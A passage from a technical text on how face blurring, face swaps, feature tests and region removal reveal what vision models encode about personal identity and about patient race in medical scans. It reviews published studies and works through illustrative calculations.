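Some classes changed a lot for a reason that has little to do with faces. Top-one accuracy fell from 50.8 to 38.0 percent for Eskimo dogs and rose from 46.3 to 63.2 percent for Siberian huskies, although most of these pictures show no human face. The two breeds look so alike that the choice between them is nearly arbitrary, and networks trained on sharp images happened to favour Eskimo dogs while those trained on blurred images favoured huskies. Top-five accuracy barely changed for either breed. Some differences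 between a retrained network and the old one are accidental.

Blurring faces in the training images also doesn't prevent a network from learning about faces later. Yang and colleagues further trained ImageNet networks on 5,000 sharp headshots to recognise attributes such as smiling and eyeglasses. On average, networks first trained on blurred faces did about as well as those first trained on the original images, though individual network designs ranged from 5 points worse to 8 points better. Yang and colleagues suggest that the networks learned their face features while training on the headshots.

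### Newer models

Those two studies used models that are now old. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, repeated the ImageNet experiment with MetaCLIP, a model of the same type as CLIP. They trained it from scratch on a collection of 2.1 billion images with captions, hiding the faces in different ways, and tested it on unedited images. The accuracies are in percent:

| Faces in the training images | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 (small pictures of objects) | Traffic signs |
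|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 64.83 | 72.75 | 35.52 |
| Blurred | 64.35 | 70.64 | 38.98 |
| Filled with their average colour | 64.83 | 72.65 | 35.50 |
| Black box | 64.38 | 71.95 | 32.94 |

Accuracy on ImageNet again fell by at most half a point. The traffic signs have no faces, yet accuracy on them rose by 3.5 points with blurring and fell by 2.6 with black boxes. The paper gives no error margins, so these changes and the half-point loss on ImageNet may all reflect chance differences between training runs.

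The face matters more when the task involves the body. Mahloujifar and colleagues also trained models to match the pixels of a person to points on the body's surface. The score fell from 63.5 to 61.7 with blurred faces and to 61.0 with black boxes. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (2026) reports a similar pattern in earlier studies. Hiding faces had little effect where the faces were small, but clearly lowered performance on COCO, where faces are larger and more frequent. Smaller models and higher-resolution images were more sensitive. The small drops on low-resolution pedestrian images may therefore not carry over to sharper cameras.

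*A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) compares CLIP-ReID, a CLIP-based re-identification model that uses the whole body, with a face recognition model on the same images of pedestrians. CLIP-ReID performed better, and combining the two gave slightly lower accuracy than CLIP-ReID alone. Clothing partly hid many of the faces in this dataset, so they provided less information than usual.

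### What follows from a small drop

If hiding faces lowers a model's accuracy by one point, the model can do its task almost as well without the face, on these images and with everything else in view. It may still use faces when they are visible and rely on another cue when they are hidden. The small drop is even weaker evidence that the model's features carry no information about who someone is. With blurred faces, BoT still ranked a correct match first in 95.0 percent of its Market1501 searches, so its features must still identify people.

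A simple calculation shows how one cue can mask another. Suppose the face alone is enough to identify the person in a share $f$ of searches, the clothing alone in a share $c$, and the two are independent. If the model succeeds whenever either is enough, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1-(1-f)(1-c), \qquad \text{drop without the face} = f\,(1-c)$$

With $f = 0.6$ and $c = 0.95$, hiding the face lowers accuracy from 98 to 95 percent. If everyone changes clothes and $c$ drops to 0.2, hiding the face lowers accuracy from 68 to 20 percent. The drop grows from 3 points to 48 even though the face is equally informative in both cases. Real models combine cues more gradually, but the drop still depends on the other cues available.

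A feature may respond only to faces and stop responding when the face is hidden, while other features that respond to clothing keep accuracy high. The face feature's paired effect would reveal this dependence on faces, which accuracy can't show. ImageNet accuracy is even less informative about identity, because a network can classify a harmonica correctly whether or not it encodes who is playing it.

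### Recognising people whose heads are hidden

Oh, Benenson and colleagues (2016), in *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media*, measured how well other cues replace the face. They used photographs from Flickr albums, with about 600 people in the test set and on average ten tagged photographs of each person. Their system combined information from the head, the body and the whole scene, and also compared people across photographs in the same album. Its accuracy in percent was:

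| | Tagged photographs from the same event | Tagged photographs from other days |
|---|---|---|
| All heads visible | 86.4 | 51.1 |
| All heads hidden | 71.3 | 23.9 |

Within one event, people usually wear the same clothes in the same surroundings, and the system recognised 71.3 percent of them with their heads hidden. Across different days, hiding the heads lowered accuracy by 27 points, compared with 15 within one event, as one would expect when clothing and setting become less useful. The remaining accuracy of 23.9 percent was still about twelve times the chance level. The edit covered the whole head, including the hair, so hiding only the face would probably have had less effect.

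Oh and colleagues also tested the part of their system that processes one photograph at a time, after training it separately for each way of hiding heads. Across different days, it recognised 47.4 percent of people with visible heads, 28.8 percent with blurred heads and 14.7 percent with black boxes. The 14-point gap between blurred heads and black boxes roughly indicates how much identifying information the blur left behind, so testing with the blur alone would have underestimated how much the system relied on heads.

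These experiments used AlexNet, a network from 2012, so current models can probably do more with the same cues. *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on a privacy system for smart glasses, lists clothing, body shape, posture and silhouette as cues for recognising people without seeing their faces. In video, a person's walk can identify them even after they change clothes.

### Generated people who can still be recognised

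Tools that hide only faces leave the body unchanged, so *ReGenHuman* (2026) replaces the whole person in a video with a generated one. This removes more cues but not all of them. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested its own anonymisation method, which keeps each person's pose and build, on CUHK03. A re-identification model still ranked the right person first in 16.9 percent of searches, compared with 33.4 percent for an earlier method.

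That re-identification model was trained only on original pictures. *MIRAGE* cites evidence that a fixed recogniser like this can substantially underestimate how much identifying information remains after editing, and that a fair test should include recognisers trained on edited images.

Lorenz, Ludwig and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Conditioning for Privacy-Preserving Data Augmentation*, ran such a test on a method that redraws people with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The method's developers had reported that a standard face recogniser could identify only 0.14 percent of the redrawn faces. Lorenz and colleagues trained their own network to give similar descriptions to original and redrawn pictures of the same person. They tested it on 3,421 people absent from its training data and excluded the original of each redrawn picture from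 the search. The network's top match was the right person in 69.7 percent of cases, or 26.3 percent with only one reference photograph per person. The two studies used different photographs, so the comparison with 0.14 percent is inexact, but the gap is large.

To a human viewer, the redrawn person looks like someone else. The diffusion model, however, receives the outline, depth and edges of the original as guidance, so that the new person fits the scene. Lorenz and colleagues removed parts of this guidance and repeated the test with about 100 people:

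| Guidance for the diffusion model | Right person found first |
|---|---|
| Outline, depth and edges | 72.1% |
| Outline and depth | 65.8% |
| Outline and edges | 64.0% |
| Outline only | 21.7% |

The background stays the same in all four versions, so it can't explain why depth or edges add more than 40 points. The background and the outline may each explain part of the remaining 21.7 percent. The test doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of edges, because faces redrawn from depth alone had nearly the same edges as the others.

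They also trained a network only on edge drawings of original photographs. When they gave it edge drawings of redrawn faces, the right person was among its ten best matches in 4.9 percent of cases. Ten random guesses among 3,421 people would include the right person about 0.3 percent of the time. Lorenz and colleagues instead compare the result with 0.03 percent, which is the chance for a single guess. Edges alone therefore carry some information about identity, though less than their comparison suggests. Training on edge drawings of redrawn faces raised the share of correct matches from 4.9 to 50.5 percent.

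If replacing a face leaves the activation unchanged, the feature may not depend on identity, or it may respond to facial structure that the edit preserved. The manipulation check should therefore use a recogniser trained on faces edited in the same way, and test it on people who were not in its training data.

The choice of edit can reduce the problem. Klomp and colleagues found that one face generator produced faces closer to the originals when it was given a blurred face instead of a black box. DeepPrivacy starts from a blacked-out face and only seven reference points, two of them on the shoulders, so it has much less of the original to copy.

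Blur is also a poor choice because it can be partly undone. Mahloujifar and colleagues searched for the sharp image that would produce a given blurred one, assuming they knew exactly how the blur worked. To protect people's privacy, they tested this on digits and licence plates instead of faces. Plate-reading software recognised 35 percent of the characters on lightly blurred plates and 88 percent after the reversal. The reversal did not help with pixelation, and a black box leaves nothing under it to recover. But a black box leaves the surroundings untouched. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a footballer whose face has been cut out but whose team shirt and number still identify him.

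## Changing who is in the picture while keeping the rest

Hiding a face can show whether a feature depends on a face being visible, but not whether it depends on whose face it is. To test that, a researcher has to replace the person and keep the rest of the picture the same. The opposite edit keeps the person and changes the expression, pose, age or lighting. Both are forms of face augmentation, which means producing altered versions of a picture of a face.

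In the earlier example, the top-activating images for a feature labelled "smile" often show the same woman, A. If the feature responds to smiles, its activation should fall when A stops smiling and hold steady when someone else smiles in her place. If it responds to A, the results should be reversed.

### Four pictures instead of two

The two edits work best together, in a two-by-two design. The following activations are invented. B is another woman, and all four pictures have the same pose, lighting and background.

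| | Smiling | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Person B | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The identity effect is the average activation for A minus the average for B. The smile effect is the average for the smiling pictures minus the average for the neutral ones:

$$\text{identity} = \frac{5.0+4.8}{2}-\frac{0.6+0.4}{2} = 4.4, \qquad \text{smile} = \frac{5.0+0.6}{2}-\frac{4.8+0.4}{2} = 0.2$$

Changing the person matters 22 times as much as changing the expression, so the label "smile" is wrong.

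The four pictures also show whether the effect of the smile depends on who is in the picture. Here the smile adds 0.2 for A and 0.2 for B, so the interaction, the difference between these two numbers, is zero. A feature that responds only to A's smile might have an activation of 5.0 for A smiling and 0.5 for the other three pictures. The average effects of identity and smile would then both be 2.25, as if the feature responded a little to each, but the interaction would be 4.5. All four activations are therefore worth reporting along with the averages.

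If the picture of A smiling is an untouched photograph and the other three are edited, traces of the editing could explain part of the identity effect. The researcher should pass all four through the same program. For a face swap, the control edit is to replace A's face with A's own face from another photograph.

### Why two people are not enough

The feature in the invented table may respond to a trait that A has and B lacks, such as a certain eyebrow shape or eye colour, rather than to A as an individual. Suppose one person in ten has the trait. A randomly chosen B has a 90 percent chance of lacking it, so the test would usually give a table like the one above. With 29 other people instead of one, the chance that all of them lack the trait is 0.9²⁹, or about 5 percent.

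More generally, if none of $n$ randomly chosen people activates the feature, the share of the population that would activate it could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

at 95 percent confidence. With 100 people, that is 3 percent. Some of the comparisons should be with people who look like A, for the same reason that a test of a feature for one car should include cars of the same model and colour.

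Measuring the smile effect also requires many people, because A's neutral face may look slightly cheerful, or the editing program may have changed her mouth too little. As with vehicles, the researcher should average the results across each person's photographs, then treat each person as one data point.

Some photograph collections already show each person with each expression. *Challenging the Classical View*, a study of how neural networks represent faces, used photographs from KDEF, which labels both the person and the expression and shows people from the front and from 45 degrees on either side. Rendered faces allow closer control. In *MYSTIQUE*, Cheng, Hyde and colleagues (2026) rendered 29 digital characters with 53 expressions, under 60 lighting conditions and from 102 viewpoints. They needed these pictures to evaluate a face-swapping program for films, but similar renderings would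 suit a two-by-two test. However, a model trained on photographs may respond differently to rendered skin.

### What a face swap leaves behind

A face-swapping program takes a driving image, which supplies the expression, lighting and scene, and one or more photographs of the target, the person who should appear in the result. The ideal training data would be pairs of pictures that show two people with the same expression in the same scene, but such pairs are rare. Many programs therefore learn by reconstructing a picture of someone from other photographs of the same person. Cheng and colleagues point out that this rewards copying from the driving image, which already shows the right face during training. When the driving image later shows someone else, some of that person's appearance carries over into the result.

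They measured this carry-over with rendered characters, for which the correct result is known. Their leak score is 0 if the jawline in the result doesn't follow the one in the driving image at all and 1 if it copies it. Six of the eight earlier programs in their main comparison scored between 0.78 and 0.95. MYSTIQUE scored 0.34, partly because its training hides random blocks of the driving image instead of a region matching the face's outline. That change alone lowered the leak score of an intermediate version from 0.82 to 0.54.

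A feature that responds to A's jawline would therefore stay active after a swap with most of these programs. A feature that responds to her hair would stay active after a swap with MYSTIQUE, which by default replaces only the face, ears and neck.

A face recogniser can also give a good score to an incomplete swap. Recognisers turn each face into a vector, and two vectors from the same person have a high cosine similarity. Faces produced by InSwapper, a widely available program, had an average similarity of 0.715 to photographs of the target, while real photographs of the target scored 0.677. Yet InSwapper had a leak of 0.81, and human raters thought MYSTIQUE's results looked more like the target in 98 percent of direct comparisons.

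Cheng and colleagues ran this comparison on their own program, and their raters agreed with each other only moderately. Still, the result shows why one recognition score is not enough, because recognisers respond little to face shape and give higher scores to swapping programs that were trained with them. A manipulation check should use a recogniser that was not used to build the swapping program, and should measure face shape separately.

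### Measuring how far the person changed

One of MYSTIQUE's training steps provides an unusually complete manipulation check. Cheng and colleagues asked a commercial image generator to replace the person in a photograph with someone of a different sex, age and bone structure, and to keep everything else the same. They then compared 500 photographs with their edited versions. This comparison covers the generator's pictures, which were used to train MYSTIQUE, not the faces MYSTIQUE produces.

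| Compared with the original photograph | Generated replacement | Another photo of the same person | Photo of another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity similarity | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Difference in expression | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Difference in head pose | 3.6° | 27.0° | 37.5° |
| Lighting correlation | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A similarity of 0.39 is lower than the score for 99.6 percent of the same-person pairs, so by that standard the edit worked. But two unrelated people score about 0.01. The generated face has moved only 47 percent of the way from "same person" to "stranger":

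$$\frac{0.73-0.39}{0.73-0.01} = 0.47$$

If a feature's activation fell by half after this edit, the feature might depend only partly on identity, or it might depend fully on identity and the edit only partly changed it. The 0.39 is also an average, and Cheng and colleagues recorded each picture's similarity but did not reject any pictures because of it. In an experiment on a feature, it would be sensible to set a maximum similarity before measuring activations and leave out the pictures above it.

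The other rows also need a reference value, because the software's estimate of expression depends partly on whose face it is. For two rendered characters with the same expression and pose, it reports a difference of 0.26, so the 0.20 in the table is no evidence that the expression changed. For head pose, the reference value is 2.6 degrees, so the edit may have turned the head by about one degree.

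A low similarity score does not prove that an edit has removed a person's identity. The tests with redrawn pedestrians showed that a recogniser trained on edited faces can detect identity that a standard one misses.

### When age, sex or skin tone changes too

Cheng and colleagues asked the generator to change the person's sex, and it did so in 15 of the 16 pairs they inspected. This suits their purpose because they wanted the new face to be as different as possible, but it would confound a test of what a feature encodes. If the activation falls when a young woman becomes an older man, the feature may respond to women, to youth or to that woman in particular.

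Choosing the replacement person carefully can separate these explanations. Cheng and colleagues compared swapping programs using four groups of 60 pairs of photographs. In one group, the two people share sex and ethnicity, have similar skin brightness and are at most 15 years apart in age. In the other three, they differ in sex, in ethnicity and skin brightness, or in age by at least 30 years.

Suppose that swaps within the matched group lower a feature's activation by 0.4, and that swaps to a person of the other sex lower it by 3.9. The feature then responds mostly to something that differs between the sexes. If the drop is instead about 4 in every group, the feature more likely responds to the individual. Swaps to a person of a different ethnicity can't separate skin tone from facial structure, because both change at once. Changing the lighting on the same person would at least show whether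 the feature responds to how bright the skin is in the picture.

Changing an attribute while keeping the person's identity is also difficult. In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) tested two image-editing programs, StyleCLIP and W+ Adapter, on photographs of celebrities. For each attribute, they increased the strength of the edit as far as it remained effective, then measured the similarity between the recogniser's vectors before and after the edit, on a scale where 1 means no change.

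| Edit | StyleCLIP | W+ Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Bald | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| East Asian | 0.12 | 0.46 |

These are the strongest edits, and milder ones would change the vector less. Even so, an edit meant only to add a smile changed the recogniser's vector a lot. In a two-by-two test, part of the apparent smile effect could therefore be an identity effect. The manipulation check has to cover both edits, requiring high identity similarity after the expression edit and low similarity after the swap.

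Researchers can study age without editing by comparing photographs of the same person taken years apart, although hairstyles and cameras will have changed too. Comparable photographs usually don't exist for sex or ethnicity. An edit that changes either one also changes the bone structure or skin that helps to identify the person, so the researcher can't fully vary the attribute and keep the same individual.

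### Searching for features that follow the person

The tests so far start with a feature and check its label, but face swaps can also help researchers search for the parts of a model that change when the person changes. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *IREU*, did this with the CLIP encoder that some portrait generators use to draw a person from a photograph. They wanted to stop generators from reproducing people who don't want to be reproduced.

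For a photograph of such a person, they made a second version with a randomly chosen face and computed the difference between the two CLIP vectors:

$$\Delta z = z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{swapped}}$$

They treated the 40 percent of entries with the largest absolute change as related to identity. They then retrained the encoder to shift those entries for this person and leave other people's vectors unchanged.

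The ranking uses one pair at a time. In a separate count over 1,000 swapped pairs, some entries ranked in the top 40 percent more often than others. When Shi and colleagues swapped the same person with ten different partners, two of the resulting lists shared about 70 percent of their entries on average, compared with 40 percent expected for random lists.

This consistency doesn't establish that the entries encode identity. Some entries of a vector vary more than others whatever changes in the image, so the same entries might also change most if only the person's hat were different. Shi and colleagues don't report dividing each entry's change by its usual variation, which would correct for this, or a same-person swap, which would show how much of the change comes from the swapping program.

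The retrained encoder worked as intended. Portraits of the person to be forgotten had a similarity of 0.01 to the original photograph, while portraits of other people kept a similarity of 0.55. Pushing the whole vector away from its original value instead reduced the similarity for other people to 0.14. Restricting the change therefore seems to protect other people's portraits, but the two methods also differ in how the new vector is chosen. Changing a random 40 percent of the entries in the same way would be a fairer comparison.

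Todorov and colleagues searched for features with a describable meaning. They trained SAEs on the vectors of four face recognisers, with 8,192 features each, about 32 of them active per face. To find a feature for "bald", they used CLIP to select 1,024 pictures that fit the description and 1,024 that don't. They scored each feature $n$ by

$$S_n = r_n^{+} - r_n^{-}$$

where $r_n^{+}$ and $r_n^{-}$ are the shares of fitting and non-fitting pictures on which it is active. They kept a feature only if CLIP also found the description true of at least 80 percent of its 10,000 top-activating images.

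Those 10,000 images include each person only once. This avoids one problem with hand labelling, where photos of a single bald celebrity could fill the list and make a feature for that person look like a feature for baldness. But it can also hide a feature for one person, because only one of the many pictures that strongly activate it can appear. Showing the activation values would help. If the first image scores 9 and the next 2, the feature probably depends on something particular to the first person.

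To test a feature, Todorov and colleagues added its direction to a face's vector and turned the result back into a picture. They compared two programs for making the pictures on four descriptions, and both programs gave changes in the same direction for all four. Strong edits along any feature in the dictionary raised the recogniser's rejection rate for same-person pairs by at most half a percentage point. Some attributes were more separate from identity than others. At their strongest effect, the "smiling" edit left a similarity of 0.86 with the original vector, while the "East Asian" edit left 0.76 and produced a smaller visible change.

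These edits change the recogniser's vector rather than the photograph, so they don't show what activates the feature. Testing this for "eyeglasses" would mean adding glasses to the person in the photograph and measuring the feature. The SAEs' reconstructions also have an average cosine similarity of only 0.77 to 0.83 with the original vectors, so roughly 31 to 41 percent of a vector's squared length is missing. The missing part may include some of what identifies a person.

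### Identity without a feature of its own

All these tests assume that any response to a particular person will show up in some feature. The model may instead spread identity over many units, none of which represents a single person.

In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) ran 22,357 photographs of 3,531 people through a face recogniser. For each of the 512 units in one layer, they calculated how much of the variation in its response came from differences between people. The average was 69.1 percent, and the lowest was 65.7 percent. With only about six photographs per person, chance alone would produce about 16 percent, and correcting for this lowers the average to about 63 percent.

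Gender explained an average of 0.45 percent of a unit's variation, and viewpoint 0.2 percent. Still, 71.5 percent of the units differed measurably between men and women, and 54.7 percent between viewpoints. Using all 512 units, a simple classifier identified gender correctly for 91.1 percent of the images, and another estimated the angle of the head to within 7.35 degrees. A single unit therefore carries a mixture of information about identity, gender and viewpoint.

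Parde and colleagues also tested small random groups of units. They measured recognition by AUC, the probability that a pair of photographs of the same person scores higher than a pair of different people's photographs. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Two units gave 0.72, four gave 0.80, sixteen gave 0.95 and all 512 gave nearly 1. The responses of different units were almost uncorrelated, so each unit adds new information.

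These figures are close to what one would expect from independent cues of equal strength. If the scores are normally distributed, $n$ such cues give

$$\mathrm{AUC}_n = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{n/2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}_2)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Starting from 0.72 for two units, the formula predicts 0.80 for four and 0.95 for sixteen, as measured. It also predicts that switching off one of the 512 units would weaken the combined cue by only 0.1 percent. Feature ablation would therefore find almost no effect for any single unit, although every unit carries information about identity.

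The two-by-two test has the opposite problem, because most units in a network like this will show a sizeable identity effect for most pairs of people. An identity effect of 4.4 is therefore little evidence about A in particular unless the unit's activation for her is well outside its range for other people.

Combinations of units may be easier to interpret. When Parde and colleagues described the same responses by principal components, which are directions ordered by how much of the total variation they account for, the information separated to some extent. Identity lay mainly along the first 150 directions, gender along roughly the next 50, and viewpoint along later ones. A researcher can use a direction in the same way as a feature. For person A, with $\bar x_A$ the average vector of some of her photographs and $\bar x$ the average over other people, the score of a new image with vector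 $x$ is

$$s_A = (\bar x_A - \bar x)\cdot x$$

Each of the four pictures in the two-by-two design then gives a value of $s_A$. These pictures must not include any photographs used to compute $\bar x_A$, or the identity effect will be too large.

There is some evidence for more specialised units. *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* distinguishes identity-selective units in a face-recognition network from the rest. Units selective for people of one race could also tell people of other races apart, and the same held across genders, so "selective" here doesn't mean that a unit responds to only one person. A narrower group, whose response to certain people stood out from the average, distinguished faces better still. Both studies examined single network units. An SAE might still combine information scattered across units into a feature for one person, if that person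 appears often enough in the data.

### Identity in models trained for other purposes

Face recognisers have to encode identity, but other models may encode it as a side effect. According to *Challenging the Classical View*, networks trained to recognise facial expressions also develop representations of identity. When a model built for another purpose can still be used to recognise people, researchers call this identity leakage.

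George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, measured the leakage from four general image models. These were CLIP, DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and SSCD, which detects copied images. They trained a linear map on the models' vectors to bring photographs of the same person closer together, then tested it on 80 new people. They set the threshold so that it should accept about one in 10,000 pairs of different people. The table shows the percentage of same-person pairs accepted on two collections of faces, before and after they removed the directions that best separate people:

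| Model | CelebA, before | CelebA, after | VGGFace2, before | VGGFace2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| DINOv3 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| CLIP | 19.8 | 13.0 | 14.1 | 2.3 |
| SSCD | 9.8 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| ArcFace (face recogniser) | 94.0 | – | 79.6 | – |

George and colleagues, who work for the identity-verification company Persona Identities, describe the leakage as minimal. It is small compared with a face recogniser's, but well above chance. A test that used no information about identity would accept about one in 10,000 same-person pairs, the same rate as for any other pairs. CLIP's rate on CelebA is nearly 2,000 times that. The exact ratio is uncertain because the CelebA test has only about 6,400 pairs of different people, too few to measure an error rate of one in 10,000.

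To find the directions to remove, they averaged the vectors for each of 320 people and calculated the directions along which these averages differ most. For CLIP, they removed 192 of 512 directions, which is many more than a single "identity" feature, although they call the identity information compact. The removal worked less well in some tests than in others, and CLIP still accepted 13.0 percent of same-person pairs on CelebA. With a classifier that compares each image to its nearest neighbours, CLIP kept about 98 percent of its original ImageNet accuracy, so the removed directions mattered little for recognising objects.

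They also compared covering the face with covering an equal area of background, in pictures cropped so that the face filled a third of the image. For face recognisers, covering the face lowered the similarity between two photographs of the same person more than covering the background did. For the general models, the two edits had about the same effect. They then compared each photograph with one of the same person in a different place and with a version of the same scene in which the face had been swapped. As they revealed more of the background, the general models' vectors came to match the scene more closely than the person.

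A CLIP feature that seems to respond to one politician may instead respond to the lectern and flags around him. If so, replacing only his face would not lower the activation, but moving his face to another scene would lower it a lot. Testing such a feature requires changing the background separately from the person.

### Recognising people from which units are active

Even the list of active units, without their activation values, can identify someone. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) studied systems in which a camera device runs the first layers of a network and sends the result to a server. To save bandwidth, the device can send only the strongest 5 percent of activations. Each message then contains the activation values and the positions of the units they belong to.

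Hoefler and colleagues trained a decoder to rebuild faces from either part. They then used a face recogniser to match each rebuilt face against photographs of 211 people, where guessing would be right 0.47 percent of the time:

| Information sent | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|
| All activations | 38.4% |
| Strongest 5%, values and positions | 24.9% |
| Positions only | 24.5% |
| Values at random positions | 1.1% |
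| Random positions only | 0.6% |

Removing the values made almost no difference, while scrambling the positions destroyed nearly all the information. The decoder's training data included other photographs of some of these people, so it might have reproduced faces from training. With a decoder trained only on people who didn't appear in the test, the positions still led to the right person in 20.8 percent of cases, about 44 times chance.

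The units in this experiment are early in the network, where each one covers a particular place in the image. Their positions probably trace a rough outline of the face. The experiment doesn't show that any of the units responds to a person. Hoefler and colleagues didn't test SAEs.

But an SAE also represents each image by a short list of active features, and these lists could easily distinguish many people. There are about 2²⁹⁸ ways to choose 32 active features out of 8,192, the size of the dictionaries in *SCOUT*, while telling 211 people apart takes fewer than 2⁸ different lists. To measure how much the lists reveal about identity, a researcher could record each feature only as active (1) or inactive (0), train a classifier on the results, and test whether it recognises the same people in new photographs with different clothes and backgrounds.

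## Patient race in medical scans, an attribute that cannot be cut out

A licence plate or a face occupies one part of a picture, so an editor can cover it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) studied an attribute that isn't confined to one part of the image. They trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. They treat race as a social, political and legal construct, not as genetic ancestry.

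Their main experiments used three collections of chest X-rays with more than 220,000 images each: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a private one from Emory University. They measured accuracy by AUC. For the label "Black", for example, this is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random Black patient than to a random patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on new patients from the collection used for training, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on the other collections. It was 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Human radiologists do no better than chance, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

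### Possible proxies

The networks might recognise race only through something that varies with it, such as body build. To test this, Gichoya and colleagues first predicted race from the possible proxies alone, without the image:

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.54–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

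None of these predicts race nearly as well as the image does. The researchers also held some proxies fixed. Within groups of patients with similar body mass index, the networks still reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, and among patients with no disease finding they reached 0.91 to 0.95. To reduce the information about bone density, the researchers capped the brightest pixels at 60 percent intensity, and the AUC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95. They could not check how much bone was still visible after this edit.

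These tests rule out the recorded variables as a full explanation, but an X-ray contains more than the records do. It shows how fat and muscle are distributed, which body mass index doesn't capture, and disease labels don't record severity. When the researchers trained a network on data with equal disease distributions, the AUC for Black patients was only 0.75, which fits poorly with the other results and isn't discussed in the main text. Balancing the data may have left too few images for training, or disease may matter more than the other tests suggest.

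### Removing parts of the image

The group's preprint, by Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), *Reading Race*, gives the detailed results for image regions. They divided each chest X-ray into a grid of three by three patches. In one series they blacked out a single patch, and in the other they kept only that patch and enlarged it to full size. They trained a new network for each version. The first number in each cell is the AUC for White patients with the patch removed, and the second is the AUC with only that patch left:

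| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.91 / 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.91 / 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.91 / 0.75 | 0.91 / 0.60 | 0.91 / 0.75 |

The second set of numbers shows that almost every part of the image contains information about race, although the first set alone would suggest that no part matters much. Banerjee and colleagues write that one ninth of the image is usually almost as good as the whole, but this is only roughly true of the top row. A network of the same design reached 0.94 on whole images.

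The patches also repeat much of the same information. If nine patches contributed equally strong, independent cues, the formula used above for the units of a face recogniser would give each one alone

$$\mathrm{AUC}_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.94)}{\sqrt 9}\right) \approx 0.70$$

The measured average is 0.80. A network that loses one patch can therefore find much of the missing information in the others.

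They also took a network trained on whole X-rays and tested it on images that showed only the lungs or everything except the lungs. The AUC was 0.68 to 0.74 for the lungs alone and 0.85 to 0.87 for the images without them, depending on the racial group. The lower AUC doesn't show that the lungs contain less information about race, because the network had never seen an X-ray with most of the body blacked out.

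Covering the areas that a heat map highlighted also lowered the AUC, although Gichoya and colleagues report that it stayed at 0.67 or higher. Without a control rectangle of the same size elsewhere in the image, it is unclear how much of the drop came from losing those particular areas.

### Filtering and loss of resolution

Filtering removes a level of detail from the whole image instead of removing a region. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe broad changes in brightness, such as the outline of the chest, and high frequencies describe edges and fine texture. If $\hat I(u,v)$ is the strength of the pattern with $u$ waves across the image and $v$ waves down it, a low-pass filter of diameter $d$ keeps only the broad patterns:

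$$\hat I_{\text{low}}(u,v) = \begin{cases}\hat I(u,v) & \text{if } \sqrt{u^2+v^2}\le d/2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A high-pass filter removes coarse structure and keeps fine detail. The researchers turned the filtered patterns back into images and trained new networks on them. With low-pass filtering, race prediction stayed accurate until the filter's diameter shrank to about 10, where the images were badly blurred. With high-pass filtering, it stayed accurate up to a diameter of 100, although the radiologists in the group could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

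Banerjee and colleagues also removed or kept one band of frequencies at a time. The AUCs for White patients follow the same pattern as those for the patches:

| Band (inner to outer diameter) | Band removed | Only this band kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10–25 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 25–50 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 50–75 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 75–100 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 100–125 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 125–150 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

The results show that race prediction does not need any one level of detail, such as the shape of the ribcage or the grain of the image. Removing all the bands from 10 to 150 at once lowered the AUC to 0.82.

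Lowering the resolution also removes fine detail. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.97 at 320 by 320 pixels, 0.92 at 80 by 80, 0.79 at 32 by 32 and 0.63 at 4 by 4. A 4 by 4 image has only sixteen grey values, so some of the information must lie in very coarse differences in brightness.

The filtering experiments retrained the network each time, so they show where information about race is available but not what the original network relied on. Gichoya and colleagues report AUCs of only 0.64 to 0.72 for a network trained on sharp images and tested on blurred ones. The network may have relied on fine detail, or it may have done poorly because it wasn't trained on blurred images.

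### What a removal test misses

Painting over the only licence plate or tag in a picture removes the information on it from the whole picture, but an X-ray with one ninth blacked out still shows nearly everything that predicts race.

Adding a control edit doesn't solve this, because the corrected effect assumes that the control doesn't change the suspected cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature responds only to race and has an activation of 5.0, and that blacking out any patch lowers it to 4.8. The corrected effect is then 4.8 − 4.8 = 0 for every patch, as if the feature had nothing to do with race.

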